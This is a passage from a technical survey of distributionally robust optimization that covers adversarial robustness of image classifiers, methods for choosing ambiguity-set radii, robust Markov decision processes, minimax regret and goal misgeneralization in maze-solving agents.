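The norm is the most that J_D can stretch a change in the input, and the √2 appears because cross-entropy rises by at most √2 per unit change in the scores. This bound is tighter than the one commonly obtained by multiplying the stretching factors of all the layers. A lower bound follows from finding a direction in which an input can move forever without leaving its region while the loss keeps rising at some rate k. Moving a tiny share of the probability very far in that direction shows that the robust risk is at least the ordinary risk plus ρk. If such a direction exists in the steepest region and is also the steepest direction there, k equals K and the robust risk is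 known exactly.

They showed this match on a network with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units. Checking every region of a large network is impractical, and pixel values have a limited range, so an image can't be moved arbitrarily far. The upper bound still holds for images, but it may again be far too high. For networks with smooth activations, Le and colleagues give a lower bound based on the steepest slope anywhere. This bound seems to need a further condition, since smoothing the corners in the one-dimensional example would still leave a steep part that the adversary can't use. Their upper bound for transformers grows like n^(H/2) for input size n and depth H, which is a factor of 10¹² for 12 blocks and n = 100.

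Their new attack is more useful in practice. It splits each image's probability, leaving part of it in place and moving the rest farther than a pointwise attack could. A fixed half-and-half split was weaker than pointwise attacks under a type-2 budget. The stronger version estimates how far each image must move before the network misclassifies it, and uses the budget on the images that need to move least. The table gives accuracies under attack for five existing networks, with a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

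| Network | No attack (%) | AutoAttack, pointwise (%) | Type 2, 2023 attack (%) | Type 2, new attack (%) | Type 1, new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 million generated images, 200 epochs | 92.2 | 67.7 | 51.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 million generated images, 2,400 epochs | 92.4 | 67.3 | 52.0 | 36.9 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 93.7 | 73.7 | 58.7 | 46.5 | 32.9 |
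| CIFAR-100 | 72.6 | 38.8 | 24.9 | 10.9 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet, transformer | 78.6 | 59.7 | 48.7 | 31.0 | 18.0 |

On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the strongest pointwise attacks that Le and colleagues tried lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points more than AutoAttack did, so the pointwise figures are probably close to the true values. The type-2 figures fell by 12 to 18 points with a single new attack and may well fall again. That drop also weakens the case for the 2025 retraining method, whose gains of 1 to 10 points depend on the older attack. Le and colleagues tested two of the same networks, but only in their original versions, and proposed no training method.

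The type-1 column looks alarming, but it doesn't describe an attacker who must keep every change invisible.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training often leads to *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy under attack keeps improving on the training images but falls on new ones. The decline typically begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the WhyShift team) found in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that training with the Wasserstein method of Bui and colleagues doesn't prevent it. They blame sampling error, since the adversary alters the training images but doesn't account for how the sample differs from the population.

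They therefore give the adversary two moves. It first moves the training distribution P̂ to some R within a Wasserstein ball, and then changes R to Q within a KL limit:

$$\mathcal Q=\left\{Q:\ \text{there is an } R \text{ with } W_p(R,\hat P)\le\varepsilon \text{ and } \mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,Q)\le\gamma\right\}$$

This KL divergence takes its arguments in the reverse order from the one in the earlier KL balls, so it stays finite when Q includes new examples. At γ = 0.1, the adversary can put up to 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5% of the probability on examples of its choice.

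Their theorem bounds the expected loss on new data under pointwise attacks of size ε by the robust risk on the training data, computed with a slightly larger Wasserstein budget ε + σ. It holds for all parameters at once with probability at least

$$1-e^{-n\gamma}\left(\frac4\delta\right)^{m},\qquad \delta=\left(\frac{\sigma}{\text{diameter}+1}\right)^{p}$$

where m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the space of possible examples. Liu and colleagues argue that m is manageable because images of this kind vary in only about 26 dimensions. But with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, γ = 0.1, p = 1 and σ = 8/255, the probability is positive only if about 900 balls are enough. A 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 would need about 10³⁹. The theorem is valid, but it guarantees nothing at the scale of their experiments.

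The training algorithm is also simpler than the theory. It alters the images in each batch with Bui and colleagues' method, then raises the weights of those with the highest losses. Reweighting can't add new examples, so the algorithm only approximates the robust risk in the theorem. The table shows accuracy under a ten-step pointwise attack at 8/255 for a medium-sized network trained for 200 epochs.

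| Dataset and training | Unaltered images (%) | Under attack, best epoch (%) | Under attack, last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pointwise | 84.8 | 52.9 | 45.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Wasserstein | 83.9 | 53.2 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Wasserstein and KL | 83.3 | 52.0 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100, pointwise | 57.4 | 29.4 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Wasserstein and KL | 56.7 | 29.0 | 23.1 |

The combined method reduced the drop from the best epoch to the last from 7.8 points to 3.4 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.1%, compared with 41.6% for pointwise training. At the best epoch, however, pointwise training was slightly ahead, and a developer can usually find a good stopping point with validation data. On a larger network, the combined method was likewise 2.5 points better at the last epoch but 1.8 points worse at the best one. It is useful when a developer can't stop early, but it doesn't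 raise the highest robustness that training reaches. The Wasserstein method alone improved on pointwise training by only 0.3 points at the best epoch.

### Using a second dataset to shrink the set

Another response to overfitting is to limit the distributions available to the adversary. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) does this with auxiliary data, such as synthetic records or digits written by other people. The method draws one type-1 Wasserstein ball around the training data and another around the auxiliary data, and protects only against distributions in both.

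They use logistic regression, for which the worst pointwise attack has an exact formula. If an attacker can move each input x by up to α, the loss for a label y of +1 or −1 becomes

$$\log\left(1+\exp\left(-y\langle w,x\rangle+\alpha\|w\|_*\right)\right)$$

Minimizing the worst-case average of this loss is a convex problem with one Wasserstein ball but NP-hard with two, even if each dataset contains a single example. Selvi and colleagues therefore solve a convex approximation. It can only overstate the worst case, so it still bounds the expected loss under attack if the true distribution of unaltered data lies in both balls. In their experiments, they chose the radii by cross-validation, which doesn't ensure that both balls contain that distribution.

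The table shows the test error for telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, with 1,000 training images and 1,000 auxiliary images, and the mean test error over ten small tabular datasets. "Mixed data" means pointwise training on the training and auxiliary data together, with a tuned weight on the auxiliary data.

| Test error (%) | ERM | Pointwise | Pointwise, mixed data | Pointwise and one ball | Pointwise and two balls |
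|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Digits, Euclidean attack of 128/255 | 99.93 | 3.36 | 2.54 | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| Digits, largest pixel change of 8/255 | 100.00 | 2.60 | 2.38 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Ten tabular datasets, Euclidean attack of 0.05 | 23.2 | 21.7 | 19.3 | 17.8 | 16.3 |

The attack formula is exact, so no attack within the same limit could raise these test errors further. Pointwise training provides nearly all of the protection on the digits. Using the two balls together removes about a third of the remaining errors under the Euclidean attack, and a quarter of the errors on the tabular data.

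Some of this gain has little to do with attacks, since the error on unaltered digits also fell by about two-thirds. In logistic regression, a Wasserstein ball acts much like a penalty on the weights, and the pointwise model had no separately tuned penalty. An ordinary penalty might have closed part of the gap.

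## Choosing the size of the ambiguity set

Every guarantee so far depends on the chosen radius, which should be large enough to cover the deployment distribution but no larger than necessary.

### Sampling error and real shifts

A radius that only has to allow for sampling error can shrink as the sample grows. For f-divergence balls, Duchi and Namkoong give a radius of ρ/n. Suppose a sample of n requests has the same mean loss (1.0) and variance (3.2) as the ten-request example. With a chi-square radius of 2.7/n, the worst-case loss is 1 + √(2.7 × 3.2/n), which is also the usual one-sided 95% confidence bound for the mean. This is 1.09 for 1,000 requests and 1.009 for 100,000.

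Duchi and Namkoong keep the radius fixed when defending against a changed population or an attacker. With the Wasserstein distance, the allowances for sampling error (ε) and deployment shift (r) add. If the population is within ε of the training data and the deployment distribution is within r of the population, then by the triangle inequality the deployment distribution is within ε + r of the training data. More data reduces ε but not r.

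### Covering the population

How large must ε be? Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, answer this for type-1 balls. If the data have d dimensions and light tails, the ball contains the population with probability at least 1 − β when its radius is

$$\varepsilon_n(\beta)=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)}$$

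for large enough n and d other than 2. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and the tails.

In high dimensions this radius shrinks very slowly as the number of training examples n grows, because matching the population means moving probability from the training examples to every place where new examples can occur, and n examples in a d-dimensional cube leave gaps of about n^(−1/d). The table ignores constant factors.

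| Dimensions | Radius with 1,000 examples | Radius with 1,000,000 examples | Data needed to halve the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 4 times as much |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.87 | about 10³⁰ times |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so the radius this formula gives for 50,000 images is less than half a percent smaller than the radius for a single image.

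According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), this rate is essentially the best possible for a ball around the sample that has to cover the population. A developer who knows more about the data can center the ball elsewhere. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) uses a known causal model to trace the data back to independent sources of noise, and builds the center from those. *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework* (2022) centers the ball on a fitted model, such as a normal distribution. With ten dimensions, unit variances and 1,000 examples, the error in the fitted mean is about √(10/1,000) = 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the table. But the radius must also cover the distance between the population and the closest model of that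 form, which more data doesn't reduce, so the method helps most when data are scarce.

### Bounding the loss with a smaller ball

A ball that doesn't contain the population distribution can still give a valid bound on the loss. For the linear classifier with a weight norm of 2, the type-1 robust risk is the average training loss plus a penalty of twice the radius. This is an upper bound on the true loss once the penalty exceeds the sampling error in the average, which is of order 1/√n in any dimension. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for linear models. With ten dimensions and 1,000 examples, again ignoring constants, the penalty falls from 1.0 to 0.06 when the ball no longer has to contain the population.

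Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describes another approach, by Blanchet and colleagues, which requires only that the ball contain some distribution whose best model is also best for the population. This again takes a radius of order 1/√n, but their proof holds only as n goes to infinity. Gao proved a finite-sample result for general losses under some regularity conditions. For balls of type 1 to 2 with a radius of order 1/√n, the true loss of every model is at most its robust risk plus an error of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The proof works because the Wasserstein penalty and the gap between true and training loss both depend on how steeply the loss varies with the data.

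*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removed the extra error term and showed that such guarantees can also cover shifts at deployment. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extended the guarantees to arbitrary transport costs and to neural networks with nonsmooth activations such as ReLUs. With a large dataset, a small radius is therefore enough to cover sampling error, and most of the radius in a security defense has to come from an estimate of the shift.

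### The excess loss in a particular environment

An upper bound on the loss doesn't show that the robust model is better than the alternatives, as Iyengar and colleagues point out. Li and colleagues therefore compare a model trained on a source distribution S with the best possible model for a target distribution T. They assume bounded data and a bounded loss that changes by at most K per unit of distance. With high probability, the excess losses in the target environment satisfy

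$$\text{ERM}\ \le\ K\,W(S,T)+(J_S-J_T)+s_n$$

$$\text{DRO}\ \le\ K\min_{Q:\,W(Q,S)\le r}W(Q,T)+\Lambda_r+(J_S-J_T)+s'_n$$

The first DRO term is K times the distance from the ball to the target. Mixtures of S and T can lie at any distance between the two, so this term equals K(W(S,T) − r) until the ball reaches the target, and zero after that. The penalty Λᵣ is how much an adversary with radius r can raise the loss of the model that does best on the source.

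The remaining terms don't depend on the radius. J_S and J_T are the lowest achievable losses in the two environments, and their difference is the same for both methods. The sampling errors sₙ and s′ₙ shrink like 1/√n.

Suppose K is 2, the target lies at a distance of 0.5, and the penalty is 0.8r. The distance term for ERM is 1.0. The distance and penalty terms for DRO add up to 0.76 at r = 0.2, 0.4 at r = 0.5, 0.8 at r = 1 and 1.6 at r = 2. The best radius is 0.5, which just reaches the target, and a radius of 2 gives a worse bound than ERM. If the source's best model were as steep as the assumptions allow, the penalty would be 2r and DRO would have no advantage at any radius.

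### What too large a radius costs

In the ten-request example, the robust risk (CVaR) is 4.0 at α = 0.2, with half the weight on the tenth request. At α = 0.15, the tenth request has two-thirds of the weight and the robust risk is 4.67. At α = 0.1, it has all the weight and the robust risk is 6, so the other nine losses don't affect the objective as long as they stay below 6.

Suppose the only alternative is a model that loses 5.9 on every request. The trainer keeps the first model at α = 0.2 but switches to the alternative at α = 0.1. Switching lowers the loss on one request by 0.1 but raises the average loss from 1.0 to 5.9.

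Wasserstein balls can produce equally abrupt changes. In an example from Li and colleagues, the learner chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and has loss |1 − xz|, where z was always 1 in training. ERM gives x = 1. DRO gives the same answer for every radius below 1, so these radii add no protection. Once the radius exceeds 1, DRO ignores the data and gives x = 0, for which the loss is 1 whatever z is.

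The decline is more gradual on real data. In Duchi and Namkoong's dog-breed experiment, accuracy on the hardest breeds improved up to a radius of 10 and then fell, a drop they attribute to excessive caution. One remedy is to minimize worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss.

### Fixing a tolerated loss instead

*Robust satisficing*, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, has no radius. The developer sets a tolerated loss τ, somewhat above the lowest achievable training loss, and solves

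$$\min_{\theta,\;k\ge0}\ k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]\le\tau+k\,W(Q,\hat P)\quad\text{for every } Q$$

where P̂ is the training distribution. The loss may exceed τ under a shifted distribution, but only in proportion to the size of the shift, and the trainer makes the rate k as low as possible. Li and colleagues' bound for this method replaces K·W(S,T) in the ERM bound with k·W(S,T), where k is never larger than K, and adds the extra training loss that the developer tolerates. DRO shortens the distance to the target, while satisficing reduces the loss per unit of distance.

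In the example with loss |1 − xz|, a tolerated loss of 0.6 gives x = 0.4. If z rises to 3, the loss is 0.2 with this choice and 2 with ERM. If z stays at 1, the loss is 0.6 with this choice and 0 with ERM. If z falls to 0.5, the loss is 0.8 with this choice and 0.5 with ERM.

Li and colleagues find that DRO has a better bound than satisficing when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because the developer can then set the radius to that size. They tested this on the two-product stocking problem with 500 random shift directions, and satisficing did worse overall than both DRO and ERM.

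Satisficing has the advantage when the developer knows the direction of the shift but badly underestimates its size. If k is 40% of K, satisficing has the better bound whenever the assumed shift is at most 60% of the true one, apart from sampling error. In a simulation of ten stores with rising demand, satisficing cost less than DRO when the assumed increase was far too small. When the assumed increase was too large and advance orders were cheap, DRO overstocked and cost much more than either satisficing or ERM. At a higher price for advance orders, DRO cost less than satisficing.

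DRO usually looks like the better choice for defending against attackers. Li and colleagues show that it may do better when the shift is in the worst possible direction, which is the one an attacker looks for.

### Calibrating the radius

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using their own formula in practice. Its constants are larger than necessary, it ignores what the sample looks like, and the loss bound can hold even when the ball does not contain the population distribution. They recommend cross-validation or bootstrapping (resampling the training data) instead. These methods suit sampling error, but a random held-out part of the training data comes from the same population as the rest, so it contains no information about how far deployment will shift.

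A small validation set from the target environment is very useful for choosing the size of the ambiguity set. In one of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations, the training data had 1,000 examples from a continuous range of groups. They chose the divergence and radius using 100 examples from a group in the middle of that range. The resulting model also did well on a rare group at the far end, with little loss of average performance. For a defense against attackers, a comparable set would consist of recorded attacks, which go out of date when attackers change their methods.

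When target data is missing, data from past environments can be used to choose the set's size. In *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026) hold out one region or period at a time and choose the setting that performs best on average across the held-out environments. Their main example shows a risk of this method. A US online retailer trained models to predict which customers would leave, using customers from before its first "buy one, get two free" promotion. For customers who arrived after the promotion, the chance that a neural network ranked a departing customer above a staying one fell from 0.729 to 0.676. Large email discounts had been associated with a higher risk of leaving, but were now associated with a lower one. No earlier offer had exceeded a 20% discount, so holding out earlier periods would probably have suggested too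 small a set.

*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius near a high quantile of earlier forecast errors and penalizes the set's size so that training can't simply inflate it. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead checks how often the robust risk covers the average loss on held-out batches. But high coverage alone is a poor goal. In the paper's stocking problem, demand lies between 0 and 1, and a radius of 1 allows every demand distribution. The robust decision is then to order the maximum, which costs exactly 1 whatever the demand, so coverage is perfect.

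A developer can also list plausible shifts and make the set just large enough to contain them. Suppose the list for the ten requests has two shifts. In the first, described earlier, the tenth request doubles, for a chi-square divergence of 0.2. In the second, the tenth request triples and two harmless ones disappear, for a divergence of 0.6. A radius of 0.6 covers both. The worst-case loss is then 2.39, slightly above the 2.2 of the second shift, because the set also contains shifts that nobody listed. Duan and colleagues fit the set more closely to the expected shifts by giving covariate shift and Y|X shift separate limits.

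The radius for an attack can be set by estimating how much the attacker can change the inputs. If an attacker controls 5% of the inputs and can move each by at most 2, the average transport cost is at most 0.1, so a type-1 radius of 0.1 is enough.

Reweighting budgets are harder to set because they depend on how rare the exploited input was. Suppose an attacker supplies a fifth of the traffic and always sends a request that normally makes up 10% of it. The request's share rises to 28%, so its weight is 2.8, which CVaR covers at any α up to about 0.36. If the request was originally one in a million, its weight would be about 200,000 and α would have to be 0.000005. In a training set of 200,000 examples, CVaR at that level is the largest loss, so covering this attack has all the problems of too large a radius.

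### When nobody knows the shift

Without any of this information, the developer faces the impossibility result for arbitrary unknown shifts that Li and colleagues cite from Sutter and colleagues (2021). Suppose a certain kind of input never occurs in training, and its correct label is "safe" in one possible deployment and "harmful" in another. The training data are the same in both cases, so any given training method produces the same model for both, and a model that gives a definite answer is wrong in one of them.

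The developer can still use variation within the training data as a rough guide to the radius. Duchi and Namkoong sort the examples by outcome into five equal groups, hold out a fifth of each, and choose the radius with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. In their simulations, this improved performance on a minority with little loss in average performance, though it was somewhat too cautious when the groups formed a continuous range. The formal guarantee still covers only distributions within the chosen radius.

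It also helps to ask how large a shift would change the decision. For the ten requests, the first model's worst-case loss over a chi-square ball is 1 + √(3.2ρ), and the second model's is always 1.2. The two are equal at ρ = 0.0125. In a shift of that size, for example, the tenth request might rise from 10% to only 12.5% of the traffic while a harmless one falls to 7.5%. DRO picks the second model at every larger radius, so a developer choosing between the two only has to decide whether to guard against larger shifts.

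## Worst-case loss and worst-case regret in reinforcement learning

An agent that acts over many steps partly determines its later inputs, whereas a classifier usually does not. Researchers model this interaction as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step, the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its *return* is the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts δᵗ times as much as an immediate one, for some discount factor δ below 1.

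In a *robust MDP*, the agent commits to a policy π, and an adversary then picks the transition probabilities P from a set 𝒫. The agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t r_t\right]$$

This is the DRO problem with return in place of loss.

### Independent choices in every state

For an arbitrary set 𝒫, even finding the worst-case return of a single fixed policy is hard. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network of one-way roads contains a tour that visits every town once and ends where it began. In the proof, an agent earns a reward only in its home town, and an adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must sum to 1, as must those on the roads into it. The adversary tries to keep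 the agent away from home, and a full tour, if one exists, does this best. Computing the worst-case return would therefore reveal whether a tour exists, which is an NP-hard problem. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst case is NP-hard.

The difficulty comes from the rule about arrivals, which ties the towns together. Most work on robust MDPs removes such ties by giving the adversary a separate set 𝒫ₛₐ for each state s and action a. Its choice in one place then doesn't restrict its choice in another. The best worst-case return V(s) from each state satisfies

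$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\ \mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\left[r(s,a,s')+\delta V(s')\right]$$

To solve this equation, the trainer starts from any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each pass cuts the largest error to at most δ times its previous size. The inner minimum is a small DRO problem over the next state, so the dual forms from earlier sections apply if the sets are divergence or Wasserstein balls.

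Independent sets also make the policy cautious, because they let the adversary combine conditions that can't occur together. Suppose a boat sails out and back. Each leg takes 1 hour with the wind and 3 hours on average against it, so the round trip averages 4 hours whichever way the wind blows. An adversary that chooses the wind separately for each leg makes it blow against the boat both times, so the trip averages 6 hours. If the boat also has an engine that takes 2.5 hours per leg, the robust policy uses it for both legs and takes 5 hours, although sailing would be faster on average in either wind.

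A milder version gives the adversary one set per state, so it must choose the outcomes of all actions in that state together. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of the field, explains that with a set for each action, the adversary can in effect see the action before it responds. Suppose one of two doors hides a reward of 1. An adversary that sees the agent's choice can always leave that door empty, so the worst-case return is 0. If the adversary must place the reward first, an agent that picks a door by coin flip has an expected return of 0.5. If the game repeats and the reward must stay behind the same door, an agent with memory knows where it is after one try. Grand-Clément uses a game like this to show that the best robust policy may have to depend on everything the agent has seen.

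### Balancing a pole

Sinha and colleagues applied their Wasserstein method to *Q-learning*, in which an agent estimates the return Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. After each move, it updates the estimate using the reward and the estimated value of the next state. In the robust version, an adversary first replaces the observed next state ŝ with

$$s'=\arg\min_{s}\left\{r(s)+\delta\max_a Q(s,a)+\gamma\,c(s,\hat s)\right\}$$

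where γ is again the price of moving away from ŝ. Their agent had to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, for at most 400 steps. It stored Q in a table of discretized states, and for this version they dropped the middle term, so the adversary considered only the immediate reward.

They trained a regular and a robust agent on the original physics, then changed the pole's mass or length by a factor of 2, or gravity by a factor of 5. The table shows the average number of steps over 1,000 trials.

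| Environment | Regular agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Lighter pole, longer pole or weaker gravity | 400.0 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The robust agent performed as well as the regular agent in the original environment and learned faster there. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the adversary made it explore more. But they compared it only with the regular agent, so the experiment can't show whether training on randomly varied physics would have worked as well. They also fixed the changes to the environment in advance, and an opponent who could push the pole at the worst moments might do more damage.

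The task suits worst-case training because a single policy can do well in almost all of these environments. The agent loses little performance in one environment by preparing for another.

### When every policy does badly

Suppose a delivery robot works in clear weather and in snowstorms, and has two policies to choose from.

| | Loss in clear weather | Loss in a storm | Largest loss | Regret in clear weather | Regret in a storm | Largest regret |
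|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow policy | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Both policies do worst in storms, so an adversary that maximizes loss always chooses a storm. The trainer then picks the slow policy, which loses 1 point less than the fast policy in storms but 6 points more in clear weather. *Regret* is the gap between a policy's result in an environment and the best result achievable there. The fast policy loses 10 points in storms, but 9 of those are unavoidable, so its regret there is only 1. An adversary that maximizes regret would choose storms for the fast policy and clear weather for the slow policy, and the trainer would pick the fast one.

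The slow policy has the lower average loss only if storms make up more than six-sevenths of deployment. That is unlikely in natural weather, but an attacker who can cause storms at will could make them that frequent. Minimizing the largest loss is then the right choice if the developer cares about total damage rather than how much of it was avoidable.

The same problem arises in supervised learning when some distributions are noisier than others. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, replace the DRO objective with

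$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\left\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]-\inf_{\theta'}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta';Z)]\right\}$$

In one example, the learner estimates a mean under squared loss and may answer 0.3 or 0.6. Under one distribution the data always equal 0.1, and under the other they are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the true means are 0.1 and 0.5. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) selects 0.6 because its largest expected loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Both losses occur under the second distribution, and 0.25 of each is noise that no estimate can remove. Regret, the extra loss relative to the better of the two answers for each distribution, excludes this noise. The largest regret is 0.21 for 0.6 and only 0.03 for 0.3, which is also closer to the two means on average.

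Minimizing worst-case regret can also select a poor model, as Agarwal and Zhang show with three models. The first loses 0 under one distribution and 1 under the other, the second loses 0.5 and 0.9, and the third loses, say, 0.51 and 0.4. Their largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret selects the second model. DRO selects the third, which loses 0.01 more than the second model under the first distribution but 0.5 less under the other. Minimax regret chooses badly here because it measures regret under the first distribution against the first model, whose loss of 0 there no acceptable model can match.

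For bounded losses and distributions that multiply no example's probability by more than B, they prove that the trained model's largest regret exceeds the best achievable one by an amount of order B/√n. This guarantee is useful only if some model has low regret under every distribution in the set. Training also takes more work than DRO because the trainer needs to know the lowest achievable loss under each distribution. The computation their algorithm requires grows in proportion to the number of distributions.

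### Learning the wrong goal

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner earns almost the same reward as going to the cheese, so the mouse may learn the *proxy goal* of reaching the corner.

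In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyze when this can happen. They call each maze or other situation a level. In ordinary levels, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In separating levels, some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a true return more than *C* below the best possible. Separating levels make up a fraction *a* of training levels and a larger fraction *b* of deployment levels.

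Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training gets within ε of the best average. If a is at most ε, one of the policies that training could produce pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than bC short of the best true return in deployment. With a = 1%, ε = 2%, b = 90% and C = 0.8, the shortfall exceeds 0.72. Training can produce such a policy because failing completely on 1% of levels lowers the average return by at most 0.01, which is less than ε. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't give its probability.

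Their second theorem shows that if a policy's largest expected regret over all mixtures of levels is within ε of the minimum achievable, then its return is within ε of the best possible in any deployment made up of these levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. A single policy can then be optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero and this policy's regret is at most ε under any mixture. In DRO terms, the ambiguity set contains every mixture of levels. A set that large would normally make a policy far too cautious, but here a level where every policy does equally badly adds no regret.

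The guarantee weakens if the agent can't tell levels apart. Suppose two mazes look identical, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A mouse that gets one try has an expected regret of at least 0.5 in one of them, whatever it does. Reducing regret below 0.5 in other levels then doesn't improve the worst case, so the policy may have a regret of up to 0.5 + ε even in levels where it could have done perfectly.

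### Mice in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these predictions in three kinds of maze on a 13 × 13 grid. The last column shows roughly how common separating levels had to be before an agent trained on randomly drawn levels learned the true goal.

| Environment | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Separating levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
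| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The experiments compared training on random levels with two methods that look for high-regret levels. Robust prioritized level replay stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it trains on and keeps the edited versions with high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could copy and vary separating levels but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one.

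In nearly every case, the regret-seeking adversaries used separating levels far more often than they occurred in the training mixture. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the true goal when separating levels had a 1% share of the mixture. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run, but extra training on random levels did not match their results. In Cheese on a Dish, at the lowest shares, 1,500 million steps on random levels did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

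Some of the difficulty in Cheese on a Dish came from the design of the agent's input. It encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the proxy goal easier to learn. When the input encoded each position once, random levels also worked fairly well at small shares.

The researchers also tried an adversary that minimizes return, as in a robust MDP. For most training mixtures in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels this adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with 18% of randomly drawn ordinary levels. Agents trained this way performed badly even on ordinary levels, because an agent gets no reward to learn from when its mouse can't reach the cheese.

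### Finding separating levels and estimating regret

An adversary can train the agent only on levels the adversary can produce. When the training mixture contained no separating levels and edits couldn't create them, the regret-based methods also learned the proxy goal. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, filled its store with separating levels even when the training mixture had none. The developer doesn't need to know the proxy goal in advance, but the level generator must be able to produce levels that break the pattern behind it. The reward must also be correct in those rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that this may not hold in practice.

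Estimating regret is harder, because it requires knowing the best possible return. The practical estimator in these experiments substituted the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. Suppose an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one. Ignoring the discount, its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0, so the adversary discards a level the agent still needs to train on. In Keys and Chests, separating levels have few chests, and agents rarely achieved a high return in them by chance. Training with ACCEL and this estimator did worse there than training on random levels.

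Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the exact values by solving each maze with a graph algorithm, which for Keys and Chests meant comparing 21,600 orders of collecting the objects. They included this method to simulate a better estimator than trainers currently have for most tasks.

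## Inputs that respond to the deployed model

An agent in a maze affects its later inputs through its own actions. A classifier can also affect its inputs, because people learn what gets a favorable decision and change their behavior. An ambiguity set built around the old data may then exclude the distribution that the new model causes.

### People who change their features

In *strategic classification*, people change their features when the gain exceeds the cost. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes this as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" makes the best possible reply for the whole population. A person with features x moves to

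$$\Delta_\theta(x)=\arg\max_{x'}\left\{u_\theta(x')-c(x,x')\right\}$$

where u is the benefit of showing features x′ to the classifier and c is the cost of getting there. Features that nobody can change, such as date of birth, have an infinite cost.

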